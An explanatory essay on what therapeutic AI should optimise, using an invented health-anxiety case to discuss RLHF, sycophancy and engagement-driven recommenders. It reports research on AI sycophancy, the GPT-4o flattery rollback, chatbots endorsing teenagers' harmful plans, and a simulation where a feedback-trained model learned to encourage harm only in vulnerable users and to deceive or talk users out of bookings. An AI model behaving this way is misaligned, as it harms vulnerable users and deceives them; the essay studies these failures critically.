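# What a therapeutic AI system should optimise: users' stated preferences, their reflective endorsement or clinical outcomes

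## Three goals that can conflict

A therapeutic AI system is one that is built or widely used to improve people's mental or physical health. The term covers apps that deliver therapy exercises and general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people now use for emotional support. Developers optimise such a system by picking a measure of good behaviour, scoring the system's replies by it, and adjusting the system until the scores rise. The measure can track what users want during a conversation, what they would approve of after careful thought, or whether their health improves. A reply that does well on one of these often does well on the others, and the dispute is about the cases where it doesn't.

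### The nightly question

In this invented case, Ruth has health anxiety, a persistent fear of serious illness that medical tests relieve only briefly. She has had headaches for two months, and her doctor has examined her and found nothing to worry about. Most nights she asks a chatbot whether the headache is a brain tumour. The chatbot replies that tumours rarely cause headaches like hers, lists the warning signs and points out that she has none of them. Within minutes she is calm enough to sleep, but the next night she asks again. During the day she finds this embarrassing, and she tells her sister that she wants to stop asking.

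One in four Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, according to a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults summarised in Salud America!'s *Chatbot Diagnosis*. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments* (2026) reports that nearly all who use chatbots for health find the information helpful.

A true and kind answer might still be bad for Ruth, because the relief it brings may not last. For *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively*, Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) interviewed ten patients with health anxiety and ten with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). In OCD, intrusive thoughts drive people to repeat acts that relieve the distress. Both groups said that relief faded fast. One woman with health anxiety described leaving the consulting room and immediately thinking of the next thing she should have asked. Only half of the health-anxious patients felt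 any better after reassurance, though eight of the ten sought it daily. The sample is tiny, and the researchers chose people who already sought reassurance to excess. *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, a study of cancer patients in remission, similarly found that anxiety fell after every form of reassurance, but only briefly, and that after some forms it later rose.

Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain how reassurance from AI could interfere with the learning that exposure therapy relies on. In exposure therapy, a patient faces the feared thing without checking and learns that it is safe from the mismatch between the disaster they predicted and what happens. An instant answer ends the uncertainty before the patient can learn this, and a chatbot keeps answering long after relatives would tire of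 it. The account is plausible, and strongest for OCD, but Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens this kind of learning. The harm to Ruth is therefore a well-motivated hypothesis, and it may be particular to people like her. *Position: The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) cites research from 2016 in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved.

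### What each goal would have the chatbot do

A momentary preference is what a user wants or approves of during an interaction, as shown by their words, ratings or behaviour. At eleven o'clock Ruth wants to hear that she has no tumour. By this standard, the best reply is quick, warm and certain, and she would happily give it a thumbs-up. Giving her that reply is defensible because she is an adult, her distress is real, and the answer is accurate as far as anyone knows. Refusing can also do harm. All twenty patients whom Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed grew more fearful when they could not get reassurance, and most kept asking or asked somebody else. Ruth might likewise turn to another chatbot if the first one simply declined.

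Reflective endorsement is the approval that a person gives, or would give, after informed and careful thought. Ruth's daytime wish to stop is weak evidence of it, since she may be speaking from embarrassment and may know nothing about how reassurance works. If somebody explained the theory to her, including its gaps, and told her how unpleasant the first nights without an answer would be, she might ask the chatbot to answer once and then remind her of her decision. She might also decide that ten minutes of comfort is worth the drawbacks. For *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) read 100 Reddit posts about OCD and AI, in which some people pleaded for help to stop and one insisted that reassurance from AI always broke the spiral. Halldorsson and Salkovskis note that people with health anxiety tend to regard their fears as rational, so someone else in Ruth's position could think hard and endorse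 even more checking.

A clinical outcome is a change in health shown by an accepted instrument or event. For Ruth, the obvious instrument is the Short Health Anxiety Inventory, a 14-item questionnaire. By this standard, the best policy is the one that most lowers her score over the following months, even if she dislikes every conversation. That probably means less reassurance and more of what Halldorsson and Salkovskis call support, which is help in coping with the distress without addressing whether she has a tumour. The switch will not be easy, because a supportive reply may seem evasive to Ruth. Seven of Halldorsson and Salkovskis's ten health-anxious patients could not recall ever seeking support for the anxiety, and five of those seven saw no difference between support and reassurance. Less reassurance does not mean silence, since Zaboski and colleagues think an environment that never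 answers is not the best one either. If the headache changed, a good clinical outcome would depend on Ruth seeing her doctor.

The last two goals can also conflict. Ruth might sincerely want to stop asking but still refuse exposure exercises, or she might care more about sleeping through the night than about her questionnaire score.

Ruth has stated two preferences, twelve hours apart, and they conflict. Telling the chatbot to follow her stated preferences, meaning what she says she wants, therefore does not help. Her revealed preference, which an observer would infer from what she does, is to come back every night.

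### What makes a life go well

One could try to choose among the goals by asking which best serves Ruth's wellbeing, meaning how well her life goes for her. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists of pleasure and freedom from suffering. They will mostly side with the clinical goal, provided that the questionnaire captures how Ruth feels. The reassuring reply meets her momentary preference and makes her feel better straight away, but a few calm minutes matter little if they help to cause another year of dread. Wanting something is also a poor guide to enjoying it, since the patients who kept seeking reassurance got nothing from it. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about a machine that would supply any experiences a person liked. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for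 life. Many would also think Ruth had lost something if a chatbot kept her serene for decades with comfortable falsehoods, though a hedonist would have little reason to object.

Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. A desire is satisfied when the desired thing happens, whatever anyone feels about it. No reply from a chatbot can satisfy Ruth's strongest desire, which is not to have a tumour. Among the desires it can help with, a theorist who counted the strongest one at the time would favour her request at eleven o'clock. Many defenders of the theory instead count the desires a person would have if they were fully informed and thinking clearly, which is close to reflective endorsement. Critics answer that a well-informed person can still want something worthless. The stock example is someone who gives up health and friendships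 to count blades of grass.

Objective-list theorists name goods that benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes accounts of this mixed kind as the most widespread, and lists goods such as physical health, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, point to a related tradition going back to Aristotle, in which living well means flourishing through virtuous action rather than having a pleasant state of mind. Health belongs on any plausible list, so these theories give the strongest support for optimising clinical outcomes. But autonomy is also on the list, so a chatbot that lowered Ruth's score by steering her without her knowledge would damage her autonomy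 to promote her health. People also disagree about what belongs on the list, and it is hard to see how something Ruth doesn't care about at all could be good for her.

Someone who is sure which family of theories is right still has questions to answer. A hedonist needs to know whether reassurance prolongs the anxiety, which is an open empirical question. A desire theorist has to say how much information and reflection is enough, and an objective-list theorist has to weigh health against autonomy. A theory of wellbeing also doesn't settle what a company's software may do to bring about what is good for Ruth. As Gabriel points out, stealing might be in someone's interest, but that doesn't entitle them to steal.

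### Gabriel's six targets

AI researchers have the same disagreement about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act according to human aims or values. Gabriel distinguished six things that people might mean by the term. The right-hand column below applies them to Ruth.

| Target of alignment | What the system does | With Ruth at eleven o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user literally tells it to do | Answers the question as she typed it |
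| Intentions | What the user means | Recognises that she is after calm as well as facts |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour suggests they prefer | Repeats the kind of reassurance that she comes back for |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | Perhaps answers once, then reminds her that she wants to stop |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the user | Works towards her health, and also her independence and her friendships |
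| Values | What it morally ought to do, by the lights of a person or a society | Also considers her sister, and other patients who need the doctor's time |

Momentary preference covers instructions, intentions and revealed preferences where they concern what Ruth wants during the conversation. Most of Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences apply to her. Many different sets of goals could produce the same behaviour. Ruth may return every night because she likes reassurance, but she could equally be lonely or acting on a compulsion she hates. Behaviour also gives little information about rare situations such as emergencies, which matter most in health. People choose things that harm them because of ignorance, addiction or because they give little weight to the future. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. Sen had deprivation in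 mind, but the point also applies to long illness. The health-anxious patients in the 2017 interviews had lived with the condition for almost ten years on average, and someone in that position may have stopped hoping for more than a quiet evening. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment.

Reflective endorsement is closest to what Gabriel calls informed preferences, but the match is loose. A person can actually give reflective endorsement when calm and informed, whereas an informed preference is always hypothetical and somebody has to reconstruct it. (Gabriel also uses the term "reflective endorsement", but for the approval that people with different moral beliefs might give to shared principles for AI.) Reconstructing a preference means correcting what people actually say and do, and the corrector's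 own views can influence the result. Informed preferences can also be imprudent, since a fully informed person may still want to harm themselves.

Clinical outcomes are only one part of a user's interests. A system that maximised Ruth's improvement on one questionnaire would be optimising a proxy, a measurable stand-in for her interests, which include much that the questionnaire doesn't measure.

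Gabriel favours values, specifically principles that people could accept as fair, partly because a principle can combine the other targets. It can leave the user in charge within limits that protect the user's interests. For example, Ruth might set the rule by day and the chatbot might follow it at night, but neither could switch off the advice to see a doctor about a new symptom. The idea is attractive, but the difficulty then becomes deciding who sets the limits.

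### The systems and their users

Some of these products exist to treat or support people, as did Ash, a wellbeing tool that has since left the market. General chatbots have a far wider purpose. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites industry reports in which emotional support makes up roughly 3% of their conversations. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a simulated friend or partner and have tens of millions of monthly users. Recommenders inside health apps are less conspicuous. They choose which exercise, article or reminder a user sees next, and one that learned from Ruth's clicks could easily fill her screen with articles about headaches.

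People who seek emotional support from AI probably get most of it from general-purpose chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a census-matched survey of 2,028 UK adults, in which 33% had used AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users (68%) had turned to general-purpose AI, and 5% to a product designed for companionship. Cost and speed help to explain this preference. Among 157 people in *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* who named general-purpose AI as a source of mental health support, 78% gave instant access as a reason for choosing it and 74% gave cost. Nearly a third of those who described its place in their lives called it their main source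 of support.

American figures are similar. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which older adults were less likely to get such support from chatbots. In *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, Gawel (2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought its help with their mental health, rising to almost half of the users in severe distress. Other estimates vary widely. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* lists results between 24% and 47% for general adult samples, and *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* attributes the variation to how researchers recruit people and what they count as support. The highest figures tend to come from online volunteers or people who already have a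 mental health condition, so they are a poor guide to the whole population.

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a nationally representative US survey of adolescents and young adults, found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody, so no parent or clinician could notice a pattern like Ruth's. Among the same users, 91.7% called the advice somewhat or very helpful. Ruth would also call her chatbot's advice helpful, so these ratings cannot show whether anyone's anxiety went down.

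## Learning from ratings given in the moment

To build a chatbot that satisfies people's momentary preferences, a developer has to turn their likes and dislikes into numbers. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is to show people pairs of replies, ask which they prefer, and train the chatbot to produce more replies like the ones they chose.

### How the training works

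The process starts with a language model that can already write fluent replies. Suppose it writes two replies to Ruth. Reply A tells her that her headache is very unlikely to be a tumour. Reply B acknowledges her fear and helps her cope with it, without discussing tumours. The developer shows both to many raters, who may be paid workers or ordinary users, and records which one each rater prefers.

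The developer then fits a reward model, which gives every reply a score, r. Most developers link scores to choices with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the two scores matters. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If raters choose A in 73% of comparisons, the difference must be ln(0.73/0.27), or 0.99, so the reassuring reply's reward is about 1 unit higher. A difference of 2 would correspond to 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible across a large set of comparisons. The reward model can then score replies that no rater has seen.

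In the last step, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) says that, in the ideal case, the chance of each reply ends up proportional to its original chance multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the reply's score and β measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose the original model gave Ruth replies A and B equally often. With β at 1, the trained chatbot gives her A 73% of the time, which is how often the raters chose it. With β at 3, it gives her A 95% of the time, although the raters chose B more than a quarter of the time.

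The same arithmetic can magnify a bias. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a user's false belief. They prove that even light optimisation increases it if agreeing replies earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Raters who favour agreement create that gap in reward, and training then amplifies their bias. The effect almost disappears when the original model hardly ever agrees with the falsehood, because there is little agreement to amplify. In their experiments on a range of models and datasets, such gaps were common and predicted whether the chatbot became more or less sycophantic.

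Reply A isn't sycophantic in this sense, because it is accurate as far as anyone knows. Even unbiased raters might choose it, and Ruth might still be worse off.

### Why later effects don't count

A rater chooses within minutes, and nobody changes the label if reassurance leaves Ruth more anxious three months later. Two replies that look equally good at the time will earn the same reward, even if one would shorten her illness and the other prolong it. A rater who knew about exposure therapy might mark reply A down, but the data would then contain the rater's forecast of the reply's effect rather than the effect.

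Developers can't easily wait and train on what happened to Ruth. In their *Position* paper on wellbeing, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues describe the obstacle as a credit-assignment problem, because it is difficult to work out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. Suppose Ruth's score on the health anxiety questionnaire falls by five points over three months. By then she has had some ninety conversations with the chatbot, and she may also have seen her doctor and changed jobs. The developer would have to divide one change in score among hundreds of replies, and most of that change may have nothing to do with any of them. A thumbs-up arrives immediately and applies to a single reply. Training progresses much faster with plentiful signals like this, so developers use immediate approval as a proxy for the benefit they can't easily observe.

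Anderson and colleagues give an example close to Ruth's. A user keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals, and the chatbot keeps replying that the other person is probably busy. Each reply is fine on its own, but over several weeks the reassurance can delay an honest look at the relationship. Ratings of single replies would never reflect that delay. Most chatbot tests have the same weakness because they cover one session at a time.

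This argument shows that immediate ratings leave out delayed effects, but it doesn't show that higher ratings go with worse outcomes. Anderson and colleagues accept immediate ratings as a reasonable target for tasks like coding and summarising. For personal guidance, they want companies to offer an optional mode trained on longer-term wellbeing. Only evidence can settle whether the responses people rate highly when they ask about their own lives are also the ones that benefit them.

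### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained almost immediately about absurd flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

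OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

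Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers on staff said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' judgment. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that an internal investigation later traced the problem to the company giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

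The episode is only suggestive evidence about preference training, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the chatbot's memory, and its account describes no test that removed the thumbs data alone. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. Users exposed the fault within days, which counts in their favour, since a person can enjoy one flattering reply and still object to a week of them. But public complaints caught only the most blatant version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to its March update, and remarks by chief executive Sam Altman implied that this update was too sycophantic as well.

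### Bad advice with good ratings

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a subtle form of flattery, in which a chatbot endorses what users have done or plan to do. They put 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of behaviour to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The cases included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with these writers 51% of the time.

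Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

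| What participants reported | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

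A developer who trained on these quality ratings would teach the chatbot to endorse people's behaviour, and so make them less willing to repair their relationships. In their letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Neither a neutral tone nor a label saying that the reply came from an AI weakened the effect of sycophantic replies on participants' judgment.

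Participants also had trouble recognising the sycophancy, and people can't mark a reply down for a bias they don't notice. Many called the sycophantic chatbot fair or honest, and Fortune (2026) reports that they rated both kinds of reply as about equally objective.

The study is limited because it measured intentions after one interaction, and the "dependence" in its title is based on what people said about coming back. It had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people feel worse about themselves. In the live chats, where the effects on judgment were smallest, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been correct to think they were in the right. Even so, in all three experiments, people gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to make amends.

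None of those participants was seeking treatment. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) reports a test closer to therapy. Clark posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots, including general chatbots, companions and dedicated therapy apps, to approve two bad ideas from each teenager. Clark counted 19 endorsements in 60 attempts, although the paper's breakdowns add up to 20. No chatbot approved of trying cocaine, and only one approved of taking a knife to school. Four supported a boy with symptoms of mania who wanted to drop out of high school, and three supported a 14-year-old who was considering a date with a 24-year-old teacher.

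Nine of the ten chatbots endorsed a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month and talk to no other human. The girl had said that her urges to harm herself eased when she isolated herself, so the plan offered relief now but would probably harm her later. Reassurance may do the same to Ruth. One explanation for the pattern is that developers have trained chatbots to refuse obvious dangers, but this training misses slower harms that sound like self-care. Clark's test can't confirm this because it didn't examine the chatbots' training. It was also a small pilot in which Clark pressed each chatbot for a clear answer and praised it for being supportive.

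### When only a few users reward harm

Most people would presumably give a thumbs-down to a therapist who encouraged them to take drugs. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used a simulation to test whether these ratings would outweigh those of the few who approved. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users. In the therapy scenario, simulated users wanted to do something harmful and approved of replies that encouraged them. Despite earlier safety training, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

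The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users respond this way, and gave every user a short background that hinted at their character. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else sensible advice. The majority's ratings didn't protect the minority, because the model could tell the groups apart and earn the most reward by treating them differently. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data hardly helped, even when they made up 75% of it. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some scenarios, but in a travel-booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking.

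The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers decided what those users would approve of. It therefore showed what this kind of training could produce if some users rewarded harmful replies.

There is evidence that some users approve of risky replies. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. They used automated tools so that no one read private messages. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful,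 honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

These results support the assumption behind the 2024 simulation, but they don't show whether training on real ratings would make a chatbot single out vulnerable people. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. The researchers also note that the high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer to someone else, in which case it isn't obvious that a developer should overrule that desire.

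### Are users the best judges?

Ruth knows things about her life that no developer does. She can tell whether a reply answered the question she was really asking and whether it was condescending. She knows whether there is anyone she could phone at eleven at night. A company that ignored her ratings would have to guess at all this, for her and for millions of other people. Despite their findings about approval, Sharma and colleagues argue that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI which substitutes its own judgments risks disempowering them, even if this is meant to help.

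Users' ratings are also practical because they cost the developer nothing, keep arriving, and can help a system adapt to different people. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that preference training produces chatbots that most people find easy to use, and that a chatbot trained for long-term wellbeing could come across as intrusive or moralising. People who stop using a chatbot because it lectures them don't benefit from its better advice.

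Expert opinion can't simply replace users' ratings. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, recruited people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors. These raters judged replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline without being told who or what had written them. They scored GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. In a second study, edits guided by experts' suggestions made replies less sycophantic but didn't consistently make raters prefer them. Few of these experts were probably clinicians, and a psychiatrist might judge Ruth's two replies differently, but would still be rating them in the moment. Experts can add something that users miss, as OpenAI's testers did, but their opinion doesn't measure what helps.

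The argument for trusting users' ratings is strongest for things they can observe by the time they rate, such as clarity, tone and whether the advice fits their circumstances. It is much weaker for later effects and for facts they asked about because they didn't know them. It also fails when the reply has changed the judgment they use to rate it, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest can happen. Users also have no special authority over what is good for the other people in their conflicts.

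Some people surely notice, after enough bad weeks, that the relief never lasts, and stop approving of the reply that brings it. A defender might expect Ruth to do the same, but the patients whom Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed kept seeking reassurance even though the relief soon faded. Whether Ruth is entitled to a reply that is bad for her is a separate question about her rights.

The argument also supports listening to Ruth more than it supports the usual way of training on ratings, in which a reward model built from pooled ratings steers the chatbot towards what other people liked. Most of those people don't have health anxiety. Training on Ruth's own ratings would make better use of what she knows about her life, but it would also help the system learn which comforting replies she can't resist.

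## Learning from clicks, time spent and return visits

Most people don't give ratings, but everyone who uses an app leaves a record of what they opened, how long they stayed and whether they came back. Developers call this behaviour engagement and treat it as a revealed preference when they train recommender systems for social media and many health apps.

### How behaviour becomes a ranking

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published parts of its ranking method. For every post it might show someone, the system predicts how likely that person is to like it, reply to it, copy its link and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

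score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

X puts the posts with the highest scores at the top of the feed. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists weights that X disclosed in August 2026. A like counts for 0.5, a repost for about 1, a follow for 4, a reply for 5 and a copied link for 20.

Suppose the system is choosing between two posts for Ruth. One is a doctor's calm explanation of headaches, which she has a 10% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to. The other is a stranger's story about a missed tumour, which she has a 4% chance of liking and a 6% chance of replying to. She has a 0.1% chance of copying the link to either. If a like is worth 0.5, a reply 5 and a copied link 20, the doctor's post scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12 and the story scores 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.34. The system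 chooses the story, although Ruth is less likely to like it. If a reply counted no more than a like, the doctor's post would score slightly higher.

The company chooses the weights and changes them over time. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, cites a 2023 version in which a reply was worth 27 retweets. In 2026, a reply was worth about five reposts. What a reply shows about a reader's interests can hardly have changed that much in three years.

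This ranking is good for Ruth only if the posts she reacts to most are the ones that benefit her most, and if the heaviest weights go to the reactions that best indicate benefit. Both conditions must also hold at the top of the ranking. Even if reactions match benefit across ordinary posts, a system that searches millions of posts for the strongest reaction may find the few that provoke one without doing any good. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns that ranking posts by how long people pause on them would promote trashy content they can't help staring at. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X's system was predicting such pauses by January 2026. The system also gave negative weights to actions like blocking and reporting, so people could lower the ranking of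 some content, but only if they noticed they didn't want it.

### Two selves and one session

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that optimising for engagement can go wrong even when a company sincerely wants to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

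In their model, every user has a deliberate self, which thinks ahead, and an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. The user sees one item after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long.

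Suppose Ruth opens a health app at bedtime to read short articles. The model describes her session with four quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Ruth's session |
|---|---|---|
| v | Average value of an item to the deliberate self, while it is still interested | 3 |
| W | Value of spending the same time on something else | 1, from sleep |
| q | "Span": the chance after each item that the deliberate self still wants more | 0.75 |
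| p | "Moreishness": the chance that an item makes the impulsive self carry on | Varies |

Her session has two phases. In the first, the deliberate self is still interested, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, which is four. Each one gives her a net gain of v − W, or 2. In the second phase she has had enough but the impulsive self keeps scrolling, for an average of p/(1 − p) further items. These give her nothing and cost her W each in lost sleep. Adding the phases together gives:

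average items read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value to the deliberate self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The deliberate self doesn't open the app if the value would be negative. The table shows what happens as the developer makes the articles more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness, p | Average items read | Value to Ruth's deliberate self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
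| 0.8 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.89 (exactly 8/9) | 12 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. When content varies only in moreishness, the version that produces the longest sessions gives the deliberate self no net value. The developer sees engagement rise steadily until Ruth suddenly quits, and the length of her sessions gives no warning.

Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the developer instead found articles that held her interest for longer, raising q to 0.875 with no moreishness, she would again read eight on average, but they would be worth 16 to her rather than 4. The developer couldn't distinguish these two cases by average session length. Engagement can also mislead when impulse plays no part. Articles that took longer to get to the point might have a value of 1.5 each and a span of 0.9. Ruth would read ten instead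 of four, entirely by choice, and get 5 units of value instead of 8.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, choosing whatever keeps people longest gives them nearly as much value as possible. A library of breathing exercises might well meet these conditions, but a feed of articles about brain tumours probably wouldn't. Some moreishness can also leave the deliberate self better off, up to a point, if content that is hard to put down is more enjoyable.

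The model is theoretical, and it assumes that what Ruth's impulsive self enjoys counts towards her welfare only if her deliberate self values it too. A hedonist could object that pleasure counts whichever self feels it. The model also leaves out habits, so in it a month of late-night scrolling doesn't make Ruth any more likely to scroll the next night.

### What Twitter's ranking promoted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether what people engage with differs from what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all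 of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the newest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). They made readers angrier (0.27) and slightly happier (0.12), and lowered their opinion of those opponents (0.17). These differences are small to moderate.

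Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the newest tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the newest by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's ranking. Time spent was therefore consistent with stated preferences for tweets overall, but not for political tweets.

The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's feed, and it was less partisan. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. Giving people what they said they wanted made their feeds more pleasant and possibly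 more one-sided. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility made the feeds much less hostile without making them more one-sided, but this added a goal that users hadn't asked for.

The third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them from the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of tweets to choose from might do better. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The study measured reactions to single tweets, whereas Milli and colleagues point to longer experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no lasting effect of ranking on hostility between parties.

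Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a newer study of 715 X users with a similar result. The researchers asked people about their personal values and found that X's recommended feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values than posts that matched them. Frightening stories about illness might work the same way as angry tweets about politics, since people can feel compelled to read both. Neither study tested that, and Ruth's case suggests a complication, since on some nights she would say she wanted to see more.

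### Engagement in mental-health apps

Most mental-health apps struggle to keep their users, unlike social networks, which may hold people for too long. Linardon, Torous and colleagues (2025), in *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps*, cite research in which as few as 3% of people were still using popular mental-health apps after 30 days. Even in clinical trials, up to 70% of participants stop within a few weeks. An exercise can't help someone who never opens it, so developers track how many exercises people complete, how often they open the app and how many are still active after a month (retention).

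If use produces benefit, people who use an app more should improve more. Linardon and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials of apps for depression and anxiety to test this. In the 13 trials that reported enough data to combine, the average correlation between engagement and improvement was 0.16. That average fell to 0.11 when the researchers assumed a correlation of zero for trials that had found nothing significant and given no figures. With a correlation of 0.16, differences in engagement account for less than 3% of the variation in improvement.

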